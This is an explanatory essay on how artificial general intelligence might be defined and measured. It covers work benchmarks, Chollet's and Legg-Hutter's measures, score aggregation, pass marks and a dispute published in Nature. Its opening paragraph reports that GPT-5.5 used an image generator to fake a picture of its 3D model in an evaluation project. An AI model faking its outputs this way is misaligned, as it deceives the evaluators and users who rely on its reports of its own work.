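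Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every product failed when the benchmark launched. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of products would agree about 95% of the time. Using an AI judge instead seems to be worse. The Center for AI Safety adjusted a judge until it matched the human pass rate on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model in the right software.

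In late 2025, someone applying OpenAI's definition could have concluded from GDPval that machines matched professionals on nearly half of paid computer work, or from the Remote Labor Index that they did so on almost none of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both benchmarks, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. GDPval includes many reports, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has more design and multimedia work.

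Both benchmarks leave out physical work and work that involves talking to clients. Patwardhan and colleagues also put all the relevant background in the request, and found that models did worse when they had to work out more of it themselves. A machine could therefore score 100% on both and still be unable to do an ordinary office job.

It also matters whether "most" means most of the projects or most of their dollar value. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the Remote Labor Index projects would have done at most $24,000 of the benchmark's $144,000 worth of work, because none of those projects cost more than the $200 median.

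### When machines take over the listed jobs

If the task list includes only work that people still do for money, every job that machines take over drops off it. Doing calculations by hand, for example, would be left out, although it was the job of people called "computers" until the middle of the twentieth century. Machines could therefore keep improving without ever outperforming people at most of the tasks on the list, as long as people kept finding other paid work.

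Freezing the list creates the opposite problem. Most Americans worked in agriculture in 1800, so self-driving farm machinery could now do most of the economically valuable work on a list frozen then, without being an AGI. Patwardhan and colleagues used wage data from May 2024, which will also become outdated. *Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. The projects in the Remote Labor Index may therefore already be less typical of Upwork than when they were collected.

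Wages are also a poor measure of how much thought a task takes. They depend on how many people can do the work and how much others need it. A parent looking after a toddler does much the same work as a nanny, but unpaid. Expensive tasks also aren't necessarily hard for machines. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

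Another difficulty is that no single person can do most jobs. An accountant who matched the experts on half of GDPval's accounting tasks and failed everything else would score about 1%, because accounting is one of 44 occupations of equal size. A freelancer who completed every project in one of the Remote Labor Index's 23 fields would score about 4% if the fields were equally large, far below Fable 5's score. Neither score would show that the person lacks general intelligence. OpenAI's definition compares a machine with a workforce of specialists, which is reasonable for predicting economic effects. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to anticipate such effects, and don't claim that it tests for AGI.

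### What a system can do and what it could learn to do

The accountant could retrain as a journalist, and employers often hire people for jobs they can't yet do. GDPval doesn't measure this potential in people or machines. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore distinguish definitions that require a system to already be able to do tasks from those that require it to learn them. They argue that learning is easier to test, because a tester can measure how quickly a system learns, whereas the list of tasks it might have to do is endless. Speed provides a unit of measurement, but the tester still has to decide what the system should learn.

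Chollet worked out a definition of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which he introduced his grid puzzles. He observed that developers can buy skill at a particular task by writing the solution into a program or giving the program unlimited practice. A high score in chess may then reflect the programmer's intelligence or the size of the computer. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking account of three things:

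- **Priors** are whatever the system has before it starts learning that helps with the task, whether it comes from evolution or from a programmer.
- **Experience** is the relevant information the system receives while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of the task the system can't do by simply repeating what worked in training.

Leaving out some details, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

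Suppose a person and a program both reach a skill of 1 in a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The person has priors of 0.2 and needs 0.3 of experience, so the person scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The program has the same priors but needs 4.8 of experience, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. They play equally well, but the person learned ten times as efficiently. If training had covered every situation in the game, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and both scores would be zero too.

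Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute because each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help less than it would in chess.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) measured learning separately from starting ability. They gave a system 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, so that each rule appeared several times, each time with a new grid. The system got one penalty point for each wrong answer or extra example and 16 if it failed a puzzle. They then ran the same system again, wiping its memory before every puzzle, and calculated how much remembering had reduced the penalty.

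They also tested whether the system had become better at rules it had never seen. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, storing a program for each rule cut the cost by 65% on familiar rules but did not measurably reduce it on new ones. Retraining the model to imitate another model cut the cost by 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones. A test on familiar rules alone would have favoured the stored programs, even though only retraining measurably improved performance on new rules.

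### Why Chollet's tasks depend on human priors

A tester can't compare how efficiently two systems learn without knowing what they started with. Puzzles written in English, for example, would favor anyone who grew up speaking it. Chollet therefore tried to limit his puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas people have from early in life, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted. There are few of these ideas, so a developer can give a machine the same starting point.

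A different species would need a different list of core knowledge. Bats navigate by echoes, so they might learn an echo-based puzzle faster than any person. People's low scores would then reflect their senses more than their ability to learn. Chollet accepts that a test built on core knowledge measures human-like intelligence, and that human intelligence is only "general" in a limited sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues like his emphasis on learning but reject the comparison with people, because machines can surpass people without imitating them. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Most of the tasks this covers are still human tasks, and the rest depend on what counts as useful, which they leave others to define. Nobody can assess their definition until someone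 has chosen the tasks, although they say a good definition must be assessable.

### A measure without a list of human tasks

In 2007, Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't mention humans. They summarised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

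The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One example is noughts and crosses against a particular opponent, with a reward for winning. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could generate, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

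*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter's choice follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Performance in simple environments contributes most to an agent's score, but every environment has some weight.

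Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even for a simple agent. Finding *K*(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program. Someone could run those programs, but some would never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all the ones that don't. A program still running after a year might be about to generate the right environment. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs, but someone still has to choose the programming language.

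### How the programming language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that lists prime numbers might take one command in a language designed for number theory and dozens in another. Mathematicians often ignore this, because the lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

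Suppose agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in a maze and 0.3 in a card game, while agent B's is 0.4 and 0.8. They do equally well in every other environment, so only these two can affect which agent scores higher. In one language, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, and in another language these lengths are swapped.

| | Maze 3 bits, card game 5 bits | Maze 5 bits, card game 3 bits |
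|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9/8 + 0.3/32 = 0.122 | 0.9/32 + 0.3/8 = 0.066 |
| Agent B | 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075 | 0.4/32 + 0.8/8 = 0.113 |

Agent A is more intelligent in the first language and agent B in the second, although neither agent has changed.

In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the problem is much worse than this. For any agent that a computer can run, someone can choose a language (formally, a universal Turing machine) in which the agent's score comes as close as they like to the maximum. They do this by choosing a language in which a very short program rewards exactly what that agent does. For example, if the agent never does anything, the shortest program could generate an environment that gives rewards only until the agent first acts. That environment can have nearly all the weight, so the idle agent scores close to the maximum.

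Using a simple, conventional language instead may give sensible results, but people would have to decide which languages are natural. The choice of language determines which problems count as simple, much as the list of human priors does in Chollet's theory.

### Generality as evenness among equally hard tasks

Two agents can get the same total score even if one solves every easy task and no hard ones, while the other solves easy and hard tasks of only one kind. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring this difference separately from how much an agent can do.

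They start by arranging tasks by difficulty, *h*, and finding the share ψ(*h*) that the agent solves at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. They then calculate

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* is the area under *h* × ψ(*h*),

and define generality as 1/spread.

For example, let difficulty run from 0 to 10. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5. Its *M* is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its *M* is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is only 0.2. The second agent fails half of the easiest tasks while solving half of the hardest, which suggests it can handle only certain kinds of task.

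In one test, 48 people and 12 programs continued or completed series of letters. By this measure, two of the programs were very capable but less general than most of the people. They relied on arithmetic progressions, and they solved some difficult series of that kind but failed simple series with other patterns. This is close to what people mean by "jagged". The calculation doesn't depend on who else took the test.

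Testers still need a way to measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sometimes used a property of the task, such as the size of a maze or the complexity of a letter series, and sometimes how many others had solved it. If a tester based difficulty on human results, a robot that does advanced mathematics but can't open a door would probably have low generality. The same robot could have high generality if the tester ranked the tasks by how hard they are for machines.

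The measure also applies only to the tasks on the tester's list. On a version of the scale that runs from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.45 on the letter series and 0.31 on a set of mazes, while 419 programs for telling three species of iris apart averaged 0.75. The programs scored so high because their mistakes were concentrated on the harder flowers, but a flower classifier is not more general than a person. The measure can show that a system does poorly on some kinds of task only if the tester includes those kinds.

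### The argument that no intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that researchers should stop aiming for generality because no intelligence has it, including ours. They say that we seem general only because we judge ourselves on tasks that matter to us. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer, and people can't navigate by echolocation as bats do.

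They support this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for methods of searching for good solutions. Similar results hold for learning. Suppose you see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to predict the third. A string that starts with 11 could be 110 or 111, and every other beginning also has two possible endings. If all eight strings are equally likely, every method of prediction will be right half the time. A method can do better only by assuming something about the strings, such as that digits tend to repeat, and it will then do worse on strings that break the assumption.

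The theorem is sound, but it gives worlds without any pattern as much weight as worlds with one. Our world has many patterns, so a learner that expects them can do well across a huge range of real tasks. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments much more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that measure because no agent with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But the measure is a scale with no pass mark, so one agent can score higher than another without doing well in every environment.

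Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an agent with a fixed amount of energy must divide it among its tasks, leaving almost nothing for each as the number of tasks grows. This would be convincing if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning arithmetic helps with both tax returns and physics. They acknowledge that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. It can also hurt when the tasks conflict, which is one reason they expect a specialist such as AlphaFold to beat a system that both predicts protein structures and does laundry. They may well be right, but the success of specialists doesn't show that generality is impossible. A family doctor is worse at surgery than a surgeon but still treats a much wider range of illnesses.

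Goldfeder and colleagues report that in December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that Elon Musk endorsed the reply. Hassabis argued that human brains are "extremely general" because they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, no real person has unlimited time or memory.

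LeCun's side is right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 switches has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, answers. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list, and learning the list at one answer per second would take nearly 35,000 years. But nearly all the rules people can't learn are arbitrary lists that nobody has any reason to learn.

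Hassabis's standard doesn't help much with testing either. An ordinary laptop with enough time and memory can run any program, including one that learns, so without limits on resources it would be hard to distinguish from a person. A tester has to set those limits, and it then makes more sense to ask which useful tasks a system can learn than whether it could learn everything.

### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

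Majumdar holds that any claim about AGI must specify a mix of tasks and a resource budget, and tries to settle the matter with theorems. In his framework, a system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning, robustness and the ability to benefit from tools. Breadth means succeeding on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the tester allows.

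One of Majumdar's theorems is that the same system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. To prove it, he takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and imagines two worlds, each with only one of those tasks. But even Deep Blue has breadth in a world where chess is the only task. Majumdar also doesn't check that his system meets the remaining conditions, such as doing better with tools. The proof shows that a verdict can depend on the choice of tasks, which is hardly in doubt, but it doesn't show that two varied and sensible sets of tasks would lead to different verdicts.

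He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn the verdict, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. If the tester allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system never fails on the current mix, tasks it can't do must make up more than 5% of the new mix. If it already fails 4% of the time, replacing just over 1% of the mix is enough. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system is already at the limit or the tester allows no failures. The calculation is still useful because a tester can report how much the mix would have to change to overturn the verdict.

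Majumdar's proof about robustness contains a mistake. To be robust, a system's score must not fall by more than a set amount after changes such as rewording a question, except on a permitted share of tasks. Majumdar concludes that a system fails if its score falls too far on any share of tasks above zero. The proof works only when the permitted share is zero. If the tester permits 5%, a system whose score falls too far on 1% of tasks still meets the condition.

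Majumdar makes the most ambitious claim, that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. The claim is based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether it has a particular behaviour. The difficulty comes from programs that might run forever. But Majumdar's framework includes a resource budget, and if that budget limits running time, a tester can run a system until the time is up and see what it has done.

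Even without a time limit, the theorem would rule out only a method that works for every possible system. No program can decide for all programs whether they will eventually stop, but a program that prints "hello" once clearly will. Majumdar's result therefore wouldn't prevent a tester from giving one system a fixed set of tasks and counting how many it gets right.

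## Combining the scores and setting the pass mark

After running the whole battery, a tester still has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines the scores, and a pass mark to reach a verdict.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) out of 10 on each of the ten abilities in their definition.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
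| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes the 30-point rise mainly to images, audio, a larger context window and better mathematics. Vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, account for 10 of those points. The largest single gain, 7 points, was in reasoning.

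GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but nobody seems to have published a later profile. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses the original paper's scores. Epoch AI rates newer models, and gives Claude Fable 5 about 162 on its capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. But each rating is a single number, which doesn't show whether Fable 5 can store long-term memories. The calculations below therefore describe a system from 2025.

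### One profile, several totals

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability the same weight. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other tests well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. They doubt this holds for machines, so they chose equal weights to reflect their uncertainty, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
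| Average of all ten | 27% | 57% |
| Average without memory storage and speed | 30% | 67.5% |
| Average with 30% of the weight on memory storage | 21% | 44% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

Someone could defend any of these. One tester might leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and memory storage because users can paste in whatever a model has forgotten. Another might care most about whether a system could hold down a job, where nearly everything builds on earlier work, and give memory storage 30% of the weight. The other nine abilities then share 70%, and GPT-5 scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 57/90 = 44%.

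*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, says the ten-ability list offers some protection against this. Psychologists had already worked out the list's structure, so nobody can drop the abilities a system lacks without openly revising the definition. But the psychological theory doesn't specify how to weight the abilities when testing a machine, or what score the machine needs to be certified.

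With equal weights, the overall score also depends on how the list divides abilities. An older list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If a tester merges them here, GPT-5 gets 2 out of 10 for the combined ability and its average rises from 57% to 61%. Its minimum rises from 0% to 20%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

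### Whether one ability can make up for another

An average treats every point as interchangeable, so two extra points for mathematics cancel out two missing points for memory. This makes sense if the tester wants to know how many separate jobs a system could help with, but less sense if most jobs need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, and that such a system would have a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the minimum score much better than the average they use. They call the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend publishing the profile of separate scores with it.

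Taking the minimum means that no strength can make up for any weakness. That would be right if every task required every ability. But under this rule GPT-5 scores no higher than GPT-4, although it can see, hear and do calculus, and further progress on anything except memory storage would not raise its score.

A tester finds the geometric mean by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, so a single score of zero makes the mean zero. Doubling one score offsets halving another, so a rise in memory from 20% to 40% makes up for a fall in mathematics from 100% to 50%.

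*PotARCin* (2026) shows how the rule for combining scores can change which model looks better. It tests models on five skills for each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Kimi K2.5 on all five skills and averaged 79% against 73%. But Opus passed all five on 37.6% of the puzzles and Kimi on 38.6%, a tie within the margin of error. Kimi's failures must have been more concentrated on the same puzzles. If each model's failures had been independent across skills, Opus would have passed all five on 30% of the puzzles and Kimi on 20%.

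Evidence about people gives little basis for choosing between the average and the geometric mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against averaging partly because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But if most people have fairly even profiles, the two rules will rank them in much the same order. IQ tests add up the scores on their parts, as averaging does.

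Fourati also says that a system without any long-term memory can't be general, whatever its average score. But after brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. He couldn't live independently, however, so Fourati's claim seems more convincing as a statement about what a system could do unsupervised than about whether it is intelligent.

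### Fourati's compromise

Fourati wanted to penalise weaknesses without giving every uneven system a zero. He uses the power mean, which covers all the rules above except the reweighted ones. For scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, it is

*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. So a lower *p* means that strengths make up for less. Rather than choose one value, Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

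A single zero score makes *Mₚ* zero for every *p* ≤ 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is 0%. The choice of a millionth is arbitrary, and on the published profile a thousandth would give 31% and a billionth 8%. His final figure is much less sensitive to this choice, since GPT-5 would still score about 22% with no replacement.

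The bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on whether a score is zero or slightly above it. Fourati simulates a model like GPT-5 whose memory storage score has risen from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average goes up by three points, but his measure more than doubles, to about 54%. He could defend this as the right result of fixing a bottleneck, but a rise from 0% to just 1% would take the geometric mean from 0% to 39%, and the tests can hardly measure such a small change. Hendrycks and colleagues award most points on a pass-or-fail basis. In one memory test, a system has to recall at least 90% of a list of words after 48 hours, so one that recalled 80% would get no credit. A system that scores zero may therefore have some ability but have missed every pass mark.

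Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. For GPT-4, he compares his 7% with a score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match, and he uses a different benchmark for each model.

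He also applied the method to 17 common benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model remembers things from one day to the next, so even a stricter formula can't lower a model's score for forgetting.

### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues don't add the faculties together. They report the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of their ten faculties, and describe three example profiles:

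- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses".
- A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

They don't propose any of these as a pass mark for AGI, but the second is an obvious candidate because it sounds like a description of a typical adult.

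Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share above the median on all ten would be 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are correlated, which raises the share. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is still only 1 in 11.

To prove this, suppose each person has eleven independent random numbers from the same normal distribution with mean zero: a general one, *G*, and ten specific ones, *E*₁ to *E*₁₀. Their score on faculty *i* is *G* + *Eᵢ*. Half of the variance of every score comes from *G*, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on all ten faculties when −*G* is smaller than every *Eᵢ*. Since −*G* has the same distribution as *G*, the eleven numbers −*G* and *E*₁ to *E*₁₀ are independent and have the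 same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that −*G* is the smallest is 1/11.

A correlation of 0.5 between tests is realistic, because it would make the first component of a ten-test battery account for 55% of the variation, which is within Krakauer's range of 40–60% for human data. At the bottom of that range, the correlation is about 0.33, and only about 1 person in 23 scores above the median on every test.

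At a correlation of 0.5, 10 in 11 adults would fit the first profile, which describes significant cognitive weaknesses. The description of the second profile is also easy to misread, because a system exactly at the median on each of the ten faculties would match or beat only 1 in 11 adults on all of them.

The same model shows what happens with other requirements.

| Percentile required on every faculty | People who qualify if faculties are independent | People who qualify if correlations are 0.5 |
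|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 93% |
| 5th | 60% | 75% |
| 50th | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99th | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

A sample of a few thousand adults would probably contain nobody who reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, so that standard can't define "human level". Even requiring people to beat the bottom 5% on every faculty would exclude a quarter of them.

Measurement error makes it even harder for a system to meet a requirement to succeed on every faculty. Suppose a system's true ability is one standard error above the median on each of the ten faculties. It has an 84% chance of scoring above the median on any one of them but, if the errors are independent, only an 18% chance of doing so on all ten. If the tester averages the scores instead, the errors tend to cancel out. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty of each score, which is even more important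 when a system must succeed on every faculty.

### Whether a well-educated adult would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 100% as AGI. They have no human baseline, but their appendix is detailed enough to estimate roughly what a well-educated adult would score.

For example, a system earns one point for each of the ten speed tests on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Roughly half of well-educated adults will miss any given point, so as a group they will average about 5 out of 10. Six fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, use the same scoring.

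Imagine an adult who gets full marks on everything except the following.

| Part of the test | Requirement for full marks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least average on all ten tests | 5 of 10 |
| Fluency | At least typical on all six tests | 3 of 6 |
| Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles | 90th percentile | 2 of 4 |
| Algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | Competition or undergraduate level | 4 of 8 |
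| Recalling a set of words or pictures | 90% correct after 48 hours | 1 of 1 |
| Generating images and video | Includes producing a short video | 1 of 3 |

This person scores 84%. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that they know basic calculus and would get top marks in college-level school exams in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history. The paper notes that the top mark often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam. Most graduates would probably score lower, so most well-educated adults would fall short of the test's own standard, which is meant to represent the abilities of a well-educated adult.

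Lowering the pass mark to 84% or below would let the adult pass, but a system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would also pass, with 90%. The average doesn't show that the adult's missing points are spread over several abilities while the system's are all in one.

A tester could require both an average of at least 80% and a score of at least 4 out of 10 on every ability. The imagined adult passes, since their lowest score is 5, for speed. The system without memory storage fails, and GPT-5 fails both conditions. These numbers are only an illustration. Real ones should come from testing people and using each person's whole profile to see how many pass both conditions. Some people with severe impairments, including Molaison, would still fail, but there would be other evidence of their intelligence.

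### How often a system has to succeed

A score also depends on how reliably a system must do a task before the tester says that it can. Hendrycks and colleagues set widely different standards. A system needs 95% on a set of arithmetic word problems but only 80% on tests of visual reasoning, and 55% on one set of questions about long documents counts as a sign of proficiency. Part of this variation reflects how hard the tests are, but saying that a system "can" do a task still implies a different level of reliability in each case.

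The success rate a tester requires can greatly change the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, or at least two working days, for a 50% success rate, but at only about 3 hours for an 80% success rate.

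Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizon much further. METR assumes that success falls along a smooth (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. A curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours reaches 90% at a little over an hour and 99% at about four minutes. The last two figures are rough, because the curve may not hold so far from the data and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But they suggest that a pass mark of 99% would give a very different result from one of 50%.

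The right success rate depends on what happens after a failure. If a programmer can check a result quickly, a system that works half the time is useful, since three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If nobody notices the failure until a customer complains, even 95% may be too low. People fail at long tasks too, so comparing machines with people requires knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks.

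### A threshold, a scale or a profile

A single threshold is useful when something has to happen once a system crosses it. According to a report that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check that threshold, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

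Any pass mark will also separate systems that hardly differ. Epoch AI rates Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (margin of error 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). A pass mark of 162 would put them on opposite sides, although the data don't show that either is better.

Graded scales such as Levels of AGI make each boundary less important, because a small error moves a system by one level instead of changing the verdict from "not AGI" to "AGI". But they have more boundaries, and the tester still needs a rule for combining performance on different tasks. Reporting a profile of separate scores avoids most of these choices and keeps the information that a total hides. Someone deciding whether to let a system run a project unsupervised can look at its scores for memory and planning and ignore its score for rhythm. But a profile doesn't provide a verdict for people who need a yes or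 no.

The question of whether a system is an AGI can have an answer even though the boundary of AGI is vague, despite what some people conclude from all this. A pocket calculator, for example, is clearly not an AGI. The word "heap" is vague in the same way. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain is not a heap and a lorryload is.

GPT-5's profile is also a fairly clear case. Its score ranges from 0% to 67.5% depending on which of this section's rules the tester uses, so it falls short of 90% under all of them. To raise it to 90% by leaving abilities out, a tester would have to drop six of the ten and keep only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. No plausible argument about weights would justify dropping that many.

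A system with full marks on nine abilities and a zero for memory storage does very well if the scores are averaged, but fails completely if only the lowest score counts. To prepare for such cases, a tester could choose a few defensible rules for combining the scores before seeing any of them. If the rules agree, the tester can give a verdict. Otherwise the system is a borderline case, and the tester should report that along with the profile of scores and the rules that disagreed.

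## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

People usually claim that AGI has arrived after a company releases an impressive model, and they define AGI only after seeing the model's scores, if at all. Anyone judging the claim has to work out which test the speaker has in mind and whether the system has taken it.

### A short procedure

1. Identify the system, including its harness and tools. Results from the company's other models don't count.
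2. Write down the speaker's five choices: which people, which tasks, what conditions, which aggregation rule and what pass mark. If one is missing, try several plausible readings and see whether the verdict changes.
3. Find out whether the speaker made each choice before or after seeing the result.
4. Try the rule on an ordinary adult and on a narrow system such as Deep Blue. If the adult fails or Deep Blue passes, the rule may still be useful, but it doesn't mark where general intelligence begins.
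5. Compare the rule with the published evidence and record "passed", "not passed" or "never tested".

It matters when the test is chosen, because someone claiming AGI who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever test the system happened to pass. If a system has a 20% chance of beating the human baseline on each of ten independent tests, it has an 89% chance of beating at least one. A test chosen afterwards can still be a good one, but the person making the claim needs a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on the result.

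### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already had human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and a University of California article by Erika Johnson explain their reasoning. Chen's group assumes that people are generally intelligent, and informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also don't require a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.

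We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the other main premise of Chen's group is that we should judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

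Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They consider high scores on fixed tests poor evidence of this, because developers can train models on the test questions or on similar ones. They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't mean pigeons can reason flexibly about other things.

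| Choice | Chen's group | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Individual humans | Not specified |
| Tasks | Conversation, olympiads, expert problems, creative and practical reasoning | Varied tasks, including ones that are new to the system |
| Conditions | Judge behaviour alone, as with people | Include uncertainty and changing goals, and consider how the system gets its answers |
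| Aggregation | Evidence accumulates, and no single test decides | No formula, but systematic failures count against the system |
| Pass mark | No exact threshold | No exact threshold |

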